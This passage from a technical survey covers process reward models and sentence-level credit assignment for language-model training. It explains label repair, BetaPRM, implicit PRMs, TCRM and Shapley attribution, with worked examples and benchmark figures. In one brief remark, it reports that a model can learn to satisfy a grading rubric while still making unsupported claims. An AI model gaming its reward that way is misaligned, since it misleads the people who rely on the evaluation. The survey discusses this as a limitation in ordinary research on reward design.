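The filter removes disputed solutions instead of correcting them. In the pens example, the hard labels put the error at sentence 5, while a good judge would put it at sentence 4, so the filter would remove the whole solution. It also removes any solution in which the judge finds a mistake but the sampler always recovers. Even without those examples, the team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on more data with the same filter, found the wrong step in 56.0% of the 259 Omni-MATH solutions. Its F1 score on ProcessBench was 73.5, and its best-of-8 score of 67.6 finally beat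 the majority vote.

Hard and soft labels gave similar results on the raw data, but after filtering, hard labels did much better on both tests. The team argues that a step is either correct or not, so a label of 0.6 on a correct step only blurs the difference. That argument holds if the PRM is meant to judge correctness, but as Xiong and colleagues pointed out, hard labels discard the information a PRM needs to measure progress.

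### Repairing noisy labels

Ding and colleagues tried to clean Monte Carlo labels without a stronger judge. They sample step labels only for questions that the sampler often solves, and use its correct answers to those questions as positive examples without checking each step. They give soft labels to the two steps before the first step with no successes, because the true error often lies there. They also divide each soft label by the sampler's overall success rate on the question, capping the result at 1, so that a weak sampler's labels aren't systematically lower than a strong one's.

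If the sampler solves the pens question in 80% of attempts, the label for sentence 4 becomes 0.25/0.80 = 0.31 instead of 1, and sentences 1 to 3 keep a label of 1. With 101,000 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter sampler, the method produced a PRM with an F1 score of 56.8, about the same as a PRM trained on PRM800K. The researchers estimated that the method used 6% as much inference compute as the ordinary method. Adding samples from two larger models raised the score to 59.1.

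The averages obscure a weakness on olympiad problems, where the better of the two PRMs passed only 48% of the sound solutions, while the PRM trained on human marks passed 87%. The lower-scoring PRM may have had too few examples of sound but difficult reasoning because it was trained on questions that the sampler usually solves.

Xie and colleagues use a language model as a judge, but for a narrower task. For each successful continuation, it decides whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure. Both successes after sentence 4 would therefore become failures, and that sentence's hard label would change from 1 to 0. A continuation that used the right figure without mentioning the mistake could still count as a success.

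This doesn't help with correct steps that the sampler failed to build on. For those, the researchers train a PRM on the corrected labels and compare its scores with the labels. Where the two differ by more than a set threshold, they replace the label with the score and train again. They do this three times, lowering the threshold each time. A PRM with a systematic mistake could add that mistake to its own training data. Xie and colleagues argue that most of the bad labels are already gone by then, so a large difference more often comes from a bad label than from a bad score.

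On ProcessBench, the average F1 score rose from 30.4 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after retraining. In one test solution, a step treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The original PRM gave that step 89 out of 100, and the final one gave it 36. Even after the judge's corrections, the labels disagreed with the human labels in PRM800K on about three steps in ten.

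### Predicting how reliable a score is

Some label noise comes only from the small number of continuations. If two of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.25, but that count would occur 15% of the time if the true chance of success were 0.10 and 21% of the time if it were 0.40. Ordinary training still treats 0.25 as the exact target.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead trains a PRM, called BetaPRM, to predict a range of plausible chances. At each marker, the model outputs a mean μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ, which is higher when the model is surer. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values between 0 and 1. The main part of the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to the observed count, K successes out of N. A narrow curve in the wrong place therefore costs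 more than a wide one. The spread of the curve is

standard deviation = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

With μ = 0.25, a concentration of 2 gives a standard deviation of 0.25, so the score is not very informative. A concentration of 50 reduces the standard deviation to 0.06.

The researchers trained BetaPRM on math problems with images, using 16 continuations per step. They then used its uncertainty to decide when to stop generating solutions. The system stopped if one candidate was reliably ahead. Otherwise, it wrote new continuations from a doubtful step of a rival solution. This used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions and slightly improved accuracy.

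BetaPRM was no better overall than an ordinary PRM at finding wrong steps. Across four base models, its score ranged from 0.6 points below the ordinary PRM's to 1.2 points above. That makes sense, because better statistics improve the estimate of the sampler's chance of success, which can be high even when a step is false.

### Labels from changes in answer probability

Another way to avoid the cost of sampling is to look directly at the probability a language model gives to each answer. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how much a step raises the probability of the right answer, and subtract the average rise for several plausible wrong answers:

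label = log(P(right answer with the step) / P(right answer without it)) − average of log(P(wrong answer with the step) / P(wrong answer without it))

Suppose sentence 4 lowers the probability of the correct answer, $20, from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises that of the only wrong answer, $21, from 0.1 to 0.6. Its label is log(0.2/0.6) − log(0.6/0.1) = −1.10 − 1.79 = −2.89. A sentence that changes neither probability gets a label of zero. The researchers then rescale the labels to lie between 0 and 1.

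The wrong answers are essential for training the PRM to score steps well. The researchers tested how well PRMs ranked correct steps above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A PRM trained with only the right-answer term scored 0.419, and adding the wrong-answer term raised the score to 0.765. A step can make the right answer more likely without being correct, perhaps just by making every number more likely.

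The method took 84% less time to label steps and generated 98% fewer tokens than sampling eight continuations per step. The resulting PRM also did better on ProcessBench, with an average F1 score of 34.6 against 27.7, although another comparison in the paper gives 39.5 for what appears to be the same PRM. Both of its scores are well below those of the PRMs trained on repaired labels, but Lee and colleagues used a smaller base model and only 80,000 solutions. Their label measures progress, but it tracks the model's immediate prediction of the answer instead of the results of letting the model continue writing. It still requires a known correct answer.

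### Training without step labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) removes even that requirement. To test whether the first error is at a certain step, the method puts a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after that one, then has a language model calculate the probability of those signs. Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4 after the five sentences about pens. The probability that the first error is in sentence 4 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.45, compared with 0.12 for sentence 5 and 0.08 for no error at all.

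The researchers improve these judgements by scoring several solutions in one long text, so that the signs on earlier solutions act as examples for later ones. They then train a PRM to favor the error positions that make the whole batch most probable. The joint score can be misleadingly high when every solution has its error at the same position, so the model may simply reward consistency. The researchers had to add a correction for this.

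On the four parts of ProcessBench, the trained PRM scored 8.5 to 13.3 F1 points higher than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. Its average F1 was about 48, below the 56.5 that the Qwen team got by training a smaller model on human marks. The method brings out knowledge the language model already has, so if the model consistently accepts an error, the trained PRM probably will too.

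Most of the PRMs described so far produce a number without written reasoning. A generative step judge, such as Xiong and colleagues' StepWiser, writes out its own check of the solution before giving a verdict on each step. Earlier judges of this kind needed step labels from people or stronger models, but Fan, Cong and colleagues trained one using only the correctness of whole solutions (*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

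In TIPS, the judge writes its reasoning, a label for each step and a verdict on the whole solution. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, whatever the step labels are. For each solution, training makes the judge's better-than-average attempts more likely, including their reasoning and step labels. The idea is that checking steps carefully leads to better verdicts, so training on verdicts should encourage it.

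The researchers support this with a lower bound from information theory. The information that the judge's reasoning carries about the true step labels is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (uncertainty due to wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty about the outcome once the step labels are known)

If both outcomes are equally likely before the judge reasons, the first term is 1 bit. If 10% of the judge's verdicts are wrong, the second is 0.47 bits. When the step labels fully determine the outcome, the third term is zero, so the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about those labels. If many flawed solutions still reach the right answer, the third term grows and this minimum falls, possibly to zero.

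A judge could satisfy the bound even if it could only detect that a solution contained an error, not locate it. The case for TIPS therefore rests on its test results, which are strong. Training on just 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench F1 score from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus scored about 79 when prompted to judge the same solutions, though OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9.

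Written reasoning was necessary for the improvement. In a test with a related model, training added 13.9 points when the judge wrote out its reasoning and 0.7 when it gave only labels. Responses with reasoning averaged about 1,800 tokens, compared with 48 for labels alone, so each check takes much more compute.

Fan and colleagues also found that the method failed for one 7-billion-parameter model, which kept getting better at judging whole solutions while its step labels improved and then got worse. It seems to have learned to recognize wrong solutions without finding the errors in them. Gains were also smaller, averaging 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, on tasks where a model searches for information or uses other tools. A model can fail those tasks because of something it didn't do, which leaves no wrong step to find.

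### Scoring steps by rubric in medicine

Outside mathematics, a step may have no single correct result to check. A doctor's decision to look up a treatment guideline can be sensible or careless, but not true or false. One solution is to score each step against a written list of criteria.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, did this for language models that answer medical questions using a search tool. Each step is a passage of reasoning followed by a search or an answer. The researchers worked with clinicians to write 26 yes-or-no criteria based on five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. They tested the criteria on 300 pieces of reasoning, merged those that overlapped, removed those that nearly every step passed or failed, and rewrote those that rarely applied. A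 medical expert made the final edits, which left 15 criteria.

The judge, a general-purpose language model, applies different criteria to different steps. It checks the first step for a clear question, a search step for how well it looks for evidence, and the answer for whether the model being trained has reviewed its decision. It checks the use of evidence only after a search has returned some. The researchers didn't train a separate process reward model. They compared the judge's score for each step with the scores of other steps taken in a similar situation, and added a small part of the difference to the reward for a correct final answer.

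The clinical cases illustrate what the criteria are meant to catch. In one, a 12-year-old had four patches of numb skin caused by leprosy. The untrained model chose the adult treatment for the more extensive form of the disease, on the grounds that more antibiotics should cover more disease. The trained model used the number of patches to identify the milder form and chose the treatment for it.

Across seven medical benchmarks and two model sizes, the method scored 5.8 points higher on average than training on final answers alone. To test whether scoring each step mattered, the researchers also gave the same kind of feedback on the whole response. For the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 56.5% with rewards for final answers only, 56.8% with rubric feedback on the whole response and 61.2% with feedback on each step. With feedback on the whole response, an early search gets credit or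 blame for how the model handles the evidence later.

The advantage of step feedback fell to 2.1 points for the larger model and 1.1 for the smaller one when the models had first learned from a stronger model's worked examples. Zhang and colleagues also report much higher rubric scores after training, but this is weaker evidence because the models had trained on those same criteria. They acknowledge that a model can learn to satisfy a rubric and still make unsupported claims.

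## Can a reward model learn sentence scores from judgements of whole responses?

Writing a rubric takes expert time, and most questions have neither a rubric nor an answer that a program can check. But developers have large collections of preference pairs, which compare whole responses. Several research groups have tried to derive sentence scores from these pairs, or from the correctness of final answers, without using sentence labels.

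### Subtracting one prefix score from the next

A reward model can output a number after any token, so the obvious score for a sentence is the output at its last token. But that output depends on everything up to that point, and a poor sentence after a strong passage could still get a high number. Qiu and colleagues therefore use the difference between prefix scores, the simplest measure of contribution:

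score of sentence i = r(prefix ending with sentence i) − r(prefix ending with sentence i − 1)

Suppose a reward model gives 0 to the question alone, then 1.0 after the first sentence, 1.5 after the second and 0.5 after the third. The sentence scores are the changes, +1.0, +0.5 and −1.0, so the third sentence removed two thirds of what the first two had added.

To train on preference pairs, developers have to combine the sentence scores into one response score for the Bradley–Terry loss. If every sentence has the same weight w, the middle of the response drops out:

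w × [(1.0 − 0) + (1.5 − 1.0) + (0.5 − 1.5)] = w × (0.5 − 0)

Each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the scores for the whole response and the question remain. Both responses in a pair answer the same question, so the question's score also cancels when the loss subtracts one response's total from the other's. This leaves an ordinary reward model that scores whole responses. The intermediate scores don't affect its loss, which would be the same if the outputs after the first two sentences were −40 and 7.

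### Learned weights

Qiu and colleagues avoid the cancellation with unequal weights that the model learns during training. The model computes a vector q from the whole response and a vector k from each prefix, and the weight of sentence i is

w_i = exp(q · k_i) / (sum over all sentences j of exp(q · k_j))

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The intention is that a sentence counts for more when the text up to that point is close in meaning to the full response. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the example's response score is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = −0.15. Grouping the same sum by prefix gives

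(0.2 − 0.3) × 1.0 + (0.3 − 0.5) × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.15

The outputs after the first and second sentences now affect the loss, so training can shape them, but it still doesn't determine their exact values. Sentence scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −0.8 would also give −0.15, as would many other combinations of scores and weights. Only patterns across many responses can favor one combination over another.

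The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with two responses each. They describe the labels as human preferences, although the title of the paper that introduced the dataset calls them AI feedback. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs for testing whether a reward model prefers the better response, the sentence-level model averaged 80.7% accuracy, 2.7 points above an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. About two thirds of the gain came from the reasoning category. A version that applied learned weights to the raw prefix scores, instead of the differences between them, reached 79.8%, so the weights seem to matter more than the differences.

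Qiu and colleagues then trained two policies, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval comparisons each policy won against its starting model, with the length-corrected figure in brackets.

| Reward used in training | 3B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, whole response | 71.6 (56.0) | 69.3 (59.7) |
| Ordinary model, prefix differences | 54.9 (57.9) | 68.8 (65.0) |
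| Sentence-level model, whole response | 77.3 (60.3) | 70.9 (63.4) |
| Sentence-level model, each sentence | 78.4 (60.3) | 75.7 (71.5) |

The third row uses the sentence-level model but gives the policy only one reward per response, so it shows how much of the improvement comes from a better overall score. That accounts for nearly all of the 3B policy's improvement. Rewarding each sentence gave the 8B policy another eight points after the length correction, which is the better evidence for sentence-level feedback.

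The researchers conclude from the second row that an ordinary reward model gives inaccurate sentence rewards. The raw win rates fit this conclusion, but the length-corrected win rates are higher than those with whole-response rewards. The 3B policy's responses also shrank to less than half the length, so the prefix differences may have trained it mainly to write shorter responses.

None of these results directly tests the sentence scores. RewardBench uses the weighted total, and the policy comparisons are based on whole responses. The only evidence about individual sentences is one example, in which the model gave high scores to two practical suggestions about education and a low score to the complaint that followed. Comparing the scores with human annotations, such as the highlighted errors that Wu and colleagues collected, would have been more informative.

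### Segments instead of sentences

A sentence may also be the wrong unit. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, start a new segment wherever the entropy of a trained language model's next-token prediction exceeds 1.75. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens, which makes the next one hard to predict. The end of a phrase is usually easier to predict than its beginning, so the cuts tend to fall between phrases. The boundaries adapt to the text, but they are fixed before reward training begins and the preference data don't influence them.

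Yin and colleagues' reward model outputs a separate number for each segment and averages these numbers to score the response. Every output affects the loss because none cancel out, as they would if segment scores were differences between successive outputs. Averaging assumes that people prefer responses that are better throughout. Yin and colleagues chose it after looking at their data, and they say that other datasets may need a different rule.

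They trained a 3.8-billion-parameter policy with rewards for different units and measured its length-corrected win rate against a fixed reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rate rose from 18.9% before training to 27.1% with rewards for whole responses, 27.8% with tokens and 31.1% with segments, but only to 25.6% with sentences. Qiu and colleagues found sentences better than whole responses, but the two results may not be directly comparable, because the "sentences" here ended at commas and colons as well as full stops, and the model had no learned weights for them.

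The segment result also depended on correcting for position, because typical rewards differ between the start and end of a response. The researchers estimated the mean and spread at each position and used these to rescale the rewards. Without rescaling, the policy's win rate was only 19.6%.

When Yin and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to score the same segments, the policy became worse than before training. Its win rate was 14.4%, and its average response fell from 1,473 characters to 691.

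### Why an ordinary model's early outputs mean so little

The usual Bradley–Terry loss uses only the reward model's output at the last token. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that the model can therefore minimize the loss whatever scores it gives unfinished responses. In their extreme example, it outputs zero until the last token and then the full score. In practice, the early outputs aren't completely unrelated to the last, because one network produces them all, but training does nothing to make them useful.

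*TreeBoN* (2024), which presents a method for searching among partial responses, tracks a reward model's score sentence by sentence on 100 prompts and describes the partial scores as chaotic. In one response, a single sentence raised the score by 3.70 and another lowered it by 2.66. A response could score low partway through and still finish with a very high score.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports more encouraging results on 50 prompts, where the correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. But some of that correlation may come from differences between the prompts. If a reward model scores all responses to one prompt higher than all responses to another, partial and final scores will correlate across prompts even when the partial scores don't distinguish between responses to the same prompt.

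Rashid and colleagues' solution is to train on prefixes too, giving each prefix the label of the response it came from. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the gap between two prefix scores then has a definite meaning:

σ(r(prefix A) − r(prefix B)) = probability that the response beginning with A beats the response beginning with B

The probability refers to the responses in the preference data, so a good opening will get a low score if the responses that begin with it in that data are usually bad.

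### Training every position to predict the final score

Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM) also trains the outputs along the way. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, proposes that the output at each token should equal the average final score of responses that begin with the text so far. The method adds two penalties, called regularizers, to the usual loss for each response:

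lookahead = sum over positions k before the last of (r_k − r_final)²

smoothness = sum over positions k after the first of (r_(k−1) − r_k)²

total loss = Bradley–Terry loss + 0.01 × lookahead + 0.1 × smoothness

In each squared difference, training adjusts only the earlier output and treats the later one as a fixed target. This is meant to protect the accuracy of the final score.

The lookahead penalty produces an average because it uses squared errors. Suppose half the responses with a certain opening end with a score of 2 and the other half with a score of 0. The model scores the opening without access to the ending, so it gives all these responses the same number at that point, and 1 has the smallest average squared error. The smoothness penalty produces the same average one token at a time, because each output becomes the average of the possible next outputs. It also discourages jumps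 at tokens that add little.

In reinforcement learning, a value function predicts the reward still to come. The lookahead and smoothness penalties have the same form as two standard ways of training one. Lookahead corresponds to Monte Carlo training, which learns from the final result, and smoothness corresponds to temporal-difference training, which learns from the next prediction. Nikulkov could therefore use one model both to reward a policy and to predict its rewards. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, while scores from a separate reward model were similar.

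To test the reward models' outputs partway through a response, Nikulkov showed them only the first half of each response in a preference pair and checked whether they favored the better response. Ordinary reward models mostly scored close to the 50% expected by chance. The best TCRM model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 88.9%, but the ordinary model of that size already scored 60.1%. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 52.3% to 57.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on complete responses hardly changed at any size.

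Nikulkov also gives single-token examples. In one, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers had 10 where 8 belonged. The ordinary model's score jumped around throughout, while TCRM's dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct ones followed. The difference between TCRM's outputs at two points in a response is again a prefix difference, but now it estimates how much the text between them changed the expected final score, so it measures a kind of progress towards a high reward instead of a right answer.

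### Implicit process rewards

A different kind of reward model produces scores for parts of a response without any extra penalty. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a language model and define the reward by comparing it with a fixed reference model:

r(response) = β × log(P_trained(response) / P_reference(response))

The constant β sets the scale of the reward, and training makes it high for correct responses and low for incorrect ones. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the reward splits into one term per token, and a sentence's score is the sum of its terms. Suppose the reference model assigns "Taking $4 off $24 leaves $21" a probability of 0.04 given the earlier sentences, and the trained model assigns it 0.01. With β = 0.05, the sentence scores 0.05 × log(0.01/0.04) = −0.07. Yuan and colleagues call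 the result an implicit PRM. Equal weights are not a problem here, because every token's probability is part of the response score and so affects the loss.

The sum of the terms up to a given point also predicts the final reward:

prefix score = β × log(average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations)

This is a soft average that lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. If two equally likely continuations have rewards of 0 and 1, the prefix scores close to 0.5 when β is very large but 0.97 when β is 0.05, the value the researchers used. A flawed prefix might therefore keep most of its score if the reference model could still continue it to a good response, much as a hard Monte Carlo label stays at 1 if any continuation succeeds.

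The formula holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the prefix scores are consistent with the model's own final reward, but not that the final reward is right. *Se-DPO* (2026) points out that the split of a response's score among its sentences also isn't unique. Moving 0.3 from one sentence's score to the next leaves every response score unchanged, so the predictions about which response is better stay the same. A large token score may also mean only that the reference model was uncertain at that point.

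Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, labeled by whether the final answer was correct. They used the models to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions, ranking each solution by its lowest step score. The most accurate model averaged 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for their reproduction of *Math-Shepherd*. The test didn't show whether the lowest score fell on the step that contained the error.

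### Finding the wrong step

Nikulkov compared both methods on ProcessBench. The comparison included attention-based credit, which divides an existing reward model's score among tokens according to how strongly the model attends to each one.

| Method | Base model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TCRM, trained on final answers | Llama, 8B | 44.9 |
| Implicit PRM, trained on final answers | Llama, 8B | 43.2 |
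| Attention-based credit | Llama, 8B | 24.7 |
| PRM trained on step labels | Qwen, 72B | 78.3 |

Model size doesn't explain most of the gap to the last row, since the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5. TCRM's lead over the implicit PRM is small, and three of the four versions of the implicit PRM scored higher than TCRM on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reached 53.0 with provisional step labels derived from final answers when Nikulkov described 44.9 as the best result for a model trained only on outcomes.

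The type of judgement matters even more. The TCRM model in the table learned from mathematical solutions with known outcomes, but when Nikulkov trained the same base model on general preference pairs, its F1 was 23.7. A reward model can evidently predict which half-finished response people will prefer but still be poor at finding mistakes.

One reason, which Nikulkov concedes, is that a prefix score predicts how the finished response will turn out, not how good the prefix is. In one example, a response to a question about Italy's capital begins "Rome, also known as". The score falls after "Rome" and partly recovers when the response ends correctly with "The Eternal City". The added words weren't wrong, but they could have led to an error. Like a Monte Carlo label, the score also depends on who writes the continuation, which during training is whatever models or people produced the dataset.

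Even as predictions, the scores were only approximate. If each score were the average of the possible final scores, it wouldn't correlate with the remaining error. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, which suggests that the model adjusted its score too little for what it had already read.

### Tying the score to correctness

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object to scores that depend on what comes later. Their model estimates the probability that each prefix contains an error, and it is trained only on whether the final answer is correct. They assume that a solution is correct if and only if every step is correct.

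The direct way to apply this rule is to use the highest error probability as the prediction for the whole solution. When the researchers tried this, the model soon gave meaningful predictions only at the end of the solution. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the model could minimize its loss there and ignore every earlier position. The same can happen with prefix differences when the weights are equal.

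Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average that weights each prefix in proportion to exp(p/α), where p is its error probability. Suppose the error probabilities in the pens example are 0.1 for the first three prefixes and 0.9 for the last two. With α = 0.2, the prediction for the whole solution is 0.88, compared with 0.42 for a plain average. The last two prefixes get most of the weight, but every prefix still affects the loss. Jia and colleagues prove that if α is small enough and the data meet a mild condition, the true prefix labels give the lowest possible expected loss.

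The proof relies on the weakest-link assumption, which fails whenever a solution with a faulty step reaches the right answer anyway. Training on that solution then teaches the model to treat every prefix of it as sound, even those containing the faulty step. The method still located errors better than earlier process reward models trained on outcomes.

The largest gains so far have come from letting the model write out its checks. TIPS, the method from the previous section, rewards a judge only for its verdict on the whole solution. Fan and colleagues also trained implicit PRMs from the same 4-billion-parameter model. On ProcessBench, the judge scored 77.7, while the implicit PRM scored 26.7 when trained on the same 3,200 solutions and 41.5 when trained on 197,000. Before either kind of training, the model scored 63.8 when asked to check the steps, so it already had much of the ability, and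 training it to produce implicit rewards failed to make use of it.

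## How can a reward model's single score be divided among the sentences?

Developers can leave an existing reward model unchanged and calculate how much each sentence contributed to the finished response's score. This calculation, called attribution, divides the score into shares that can be positive or negative. The shares reflect the reward model's mistakes.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

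The simplest attribution, leave-one-out, deletes a sentence and scores what remains:

share of sentence i = r(full response) − r(response without sentence i)

Dividing the score of a response with N sentences takes N + 1 calls to the reward model, one for the full text and one for each version with a single sentence removed. A sentence's share is negative if removing it raises the score.

Suppose a response has three sentences. A and B give the same reason in different words, and the reward model adds 2 points if either is present but nothing extra for both. C is a rude remark that lowers the score by 1, so the full response scores 1. Deleting A leaves the score at 1 because B still gives the reason, so A's share is 0, and likewise for B. Deleting C raises the score to 2, so its share is −1. The shares add up to −1 although the response scored 1, and a policy trained on them would get no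 credit for giving the reason.

The opposite happens when sentences are useful only together. Suppose a premise and a conclusion add 2 points to the score together but nothing separately. Deleting either one loses both points, so each sentence gets a share of 2, and the shares total 4, twice what the pair added.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members earn together. Imagine building the response by adding its sentences one at a time, and giving each sentence the change in score when it arrives. The Shapley value is a sentence's average change over all possible orders of arrival:

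| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The averages add up to 1, the full score. Whichever of A and B is added first gets 2 points, and the other gets nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so they share the credit equally. Leave-one-out measures only how much a sentence changes the score when it is added last, and a redundant sentence then changes nothing. Prefix differences use only the order in which the policy wrote the sentences, so they would give all the credit to A.

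The formula groups the orders by which sentences have already arrived:

share of sentence i = sum over all sets S of other sentences of [|S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the score of a text that contains only the sentences in S, and |S| is the number of sentences in S. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly those sentences come before i. For sentence A, the sum is 1/3 × 2 (nothing before it) + 1/6 × 0 (only B before it) + 1/6 × 2 (only C before it) + 1/3 × 0 (both before it) = 1.

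Shapley values are the only shares that meet four conditions. The shares add up to the total score. Sentences that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a sentence that never changes the score gets zero. When two scoring rules are added together, each sentence's share is the sum of its shares under the two rules. A sentence with a negative value lowers the score on average over all the orders in which the sentences can be added, though it may raise the score in some combinations.

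The drawback is that an exact calculation scores every subset of the sentences, which takes 2^N calls to the reward model for N sentences. That is 8 calls for three sentences, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

### SCAR and Owen values

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to train policies and reduces the computation in two ways. For longer responses, it divides the score among phrases or whole sentences instead of tokens. It also sorts these units into groups and calculates Owen values instead of exact Shapley values. To calculate a sentence's share, it tries different combinations of units within that sentence's group but includes or omits each other group as a whole. The number of reward model calls then grows with the square of the number of units, so ten sentences need on the order of 100 calls.

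The grouping can change the shares. Suppose three sentences, A, B and D, all give the same reason, again worth 2 points in total. Each has a Shapley value of 0.67. If A forms one group and B and D another, the two groups split the points equally, so A gets 1 while B and D get 0.5 each.

The policy receives each share as a reward when it finishes the corresponding unit. In one example, a film review calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but ends by praising a "moving" story. The reward model measures positive sentiment, and the first phrase gets −3.2 in total while the word "moving" gets +4.0. A single positive score for the whole review hides this difference.

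However, the sign of a sentence's share can depend on the zero point of the reward model's score, which is arbitrary in a Bradley–Terry model. SCAR's definition gives an empty response a value of zero, so adding 3 to the score of every non-empty text would change the Shapley values in the example from 1, 1 and −1 to 2, 2 and 0. The rude remark would then no longer look harmful. Developers can avoid this by scoring the empty response too and dividing only the difference between its score and the full response's score. Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem because a constant added to every score cancels out.

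*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) argues that Shapley values are a poor fit for parts of a single response, because swapping sentences usually changes the meaning. SCAR partly avoids this by keeping the selected sentences in their original order and varying only the hypothetical order in which they are added. But many of the resulting texts still make little sense. In the pens example, "That is over $20, so the discount applies" refers to the sentence before it, and a quarter of all subsets include it without that sentence. A low score for such a subset may reflect the missing context more than the sentence itself.

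### Attention weights

An older method needs no extra calls at all. A reward model is usually a transformer, a network that combines information from different tokens using attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Attention-based credit, which Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced, uses the last layer's weights at the point where the model computes its score. It averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescales them to cover only the response:

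share of token i = attention weight of token i × r(response)

A sentence's share of the score is the sum of its tokens' shares. Because the weights are positive, every share has the same sign as the total score. A negative share therefore means only that the whole response scored below zero. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad parts of a response get shares of the same sign, but note that a mixed response tends to score close to zero, which limits the effect on training.

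Attention weights show where the model gathers information, but not whether it raised or lowered the score. In SCAR's film review example, attention-based credit assignment gives a large share of the score to the final full stop.

Both papers compared their method with ordinary training, which rewards only the whole response, and with splitting the reward evenly among all tokens. The table gives the average reward of the trained policies.

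| Paper and task | Whole response | Even split | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Chan and colleagues, summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chan and colleagues, dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Cao and colleagues, film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Cao and colleagues, summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Cao and colleagues, dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

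The even split contains no information about which words mattered, so it shows how much of the improvement comes from giving rewards earlier. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, it accounts for 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain. SCAR's Shapley-type shares beat the even split by more than a point on all three of its tasks, most clearly in summarization. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, because one reports rewards during training and the other reports them on a test set, and the papers used different models for summaries.

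Other language models also judged the results. They preferred responses from the SCAR policy to those from ordinary training in 61.2% of summary comparisons and 56.3% of dialogue comparisons. They preferred SCAR's responses to those from training with attention-based credit in 60.3% and 54.9% of comparisons, respectively.

Both papers prove that their shares don't change which policy is best, because each response's shares add up to its original score and the ranking of responses stays the same. Random shares with the right total would also preserve the ranking, so the proofs are not evidence that the credit goes to the right sentences.

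### Turning Shapley-type scores into positive weights

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, combined several kinds of attribution. One is SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking different combinations of tokens, scoring each masked text and fitting a linear formula to the results:

predicted score = φ₀ + sum over all tokens of φ_i × z_i

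Here z_i is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is masked, and φ_i is the token's estimated share. A second method, LIME, fits the same kind of formula but weights the masked texts differently. The number of reward-model calls depends on how many masked texts developers score. A negative φ_i means the token lowers the predicted score, but the next step discards this information.

Before training, the researchers apply a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. They multiply these weights by the total score and mix the result with the original reward:

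reward = w₁ × (softmax weight of the token) × r(response) + w₂ × r(response)

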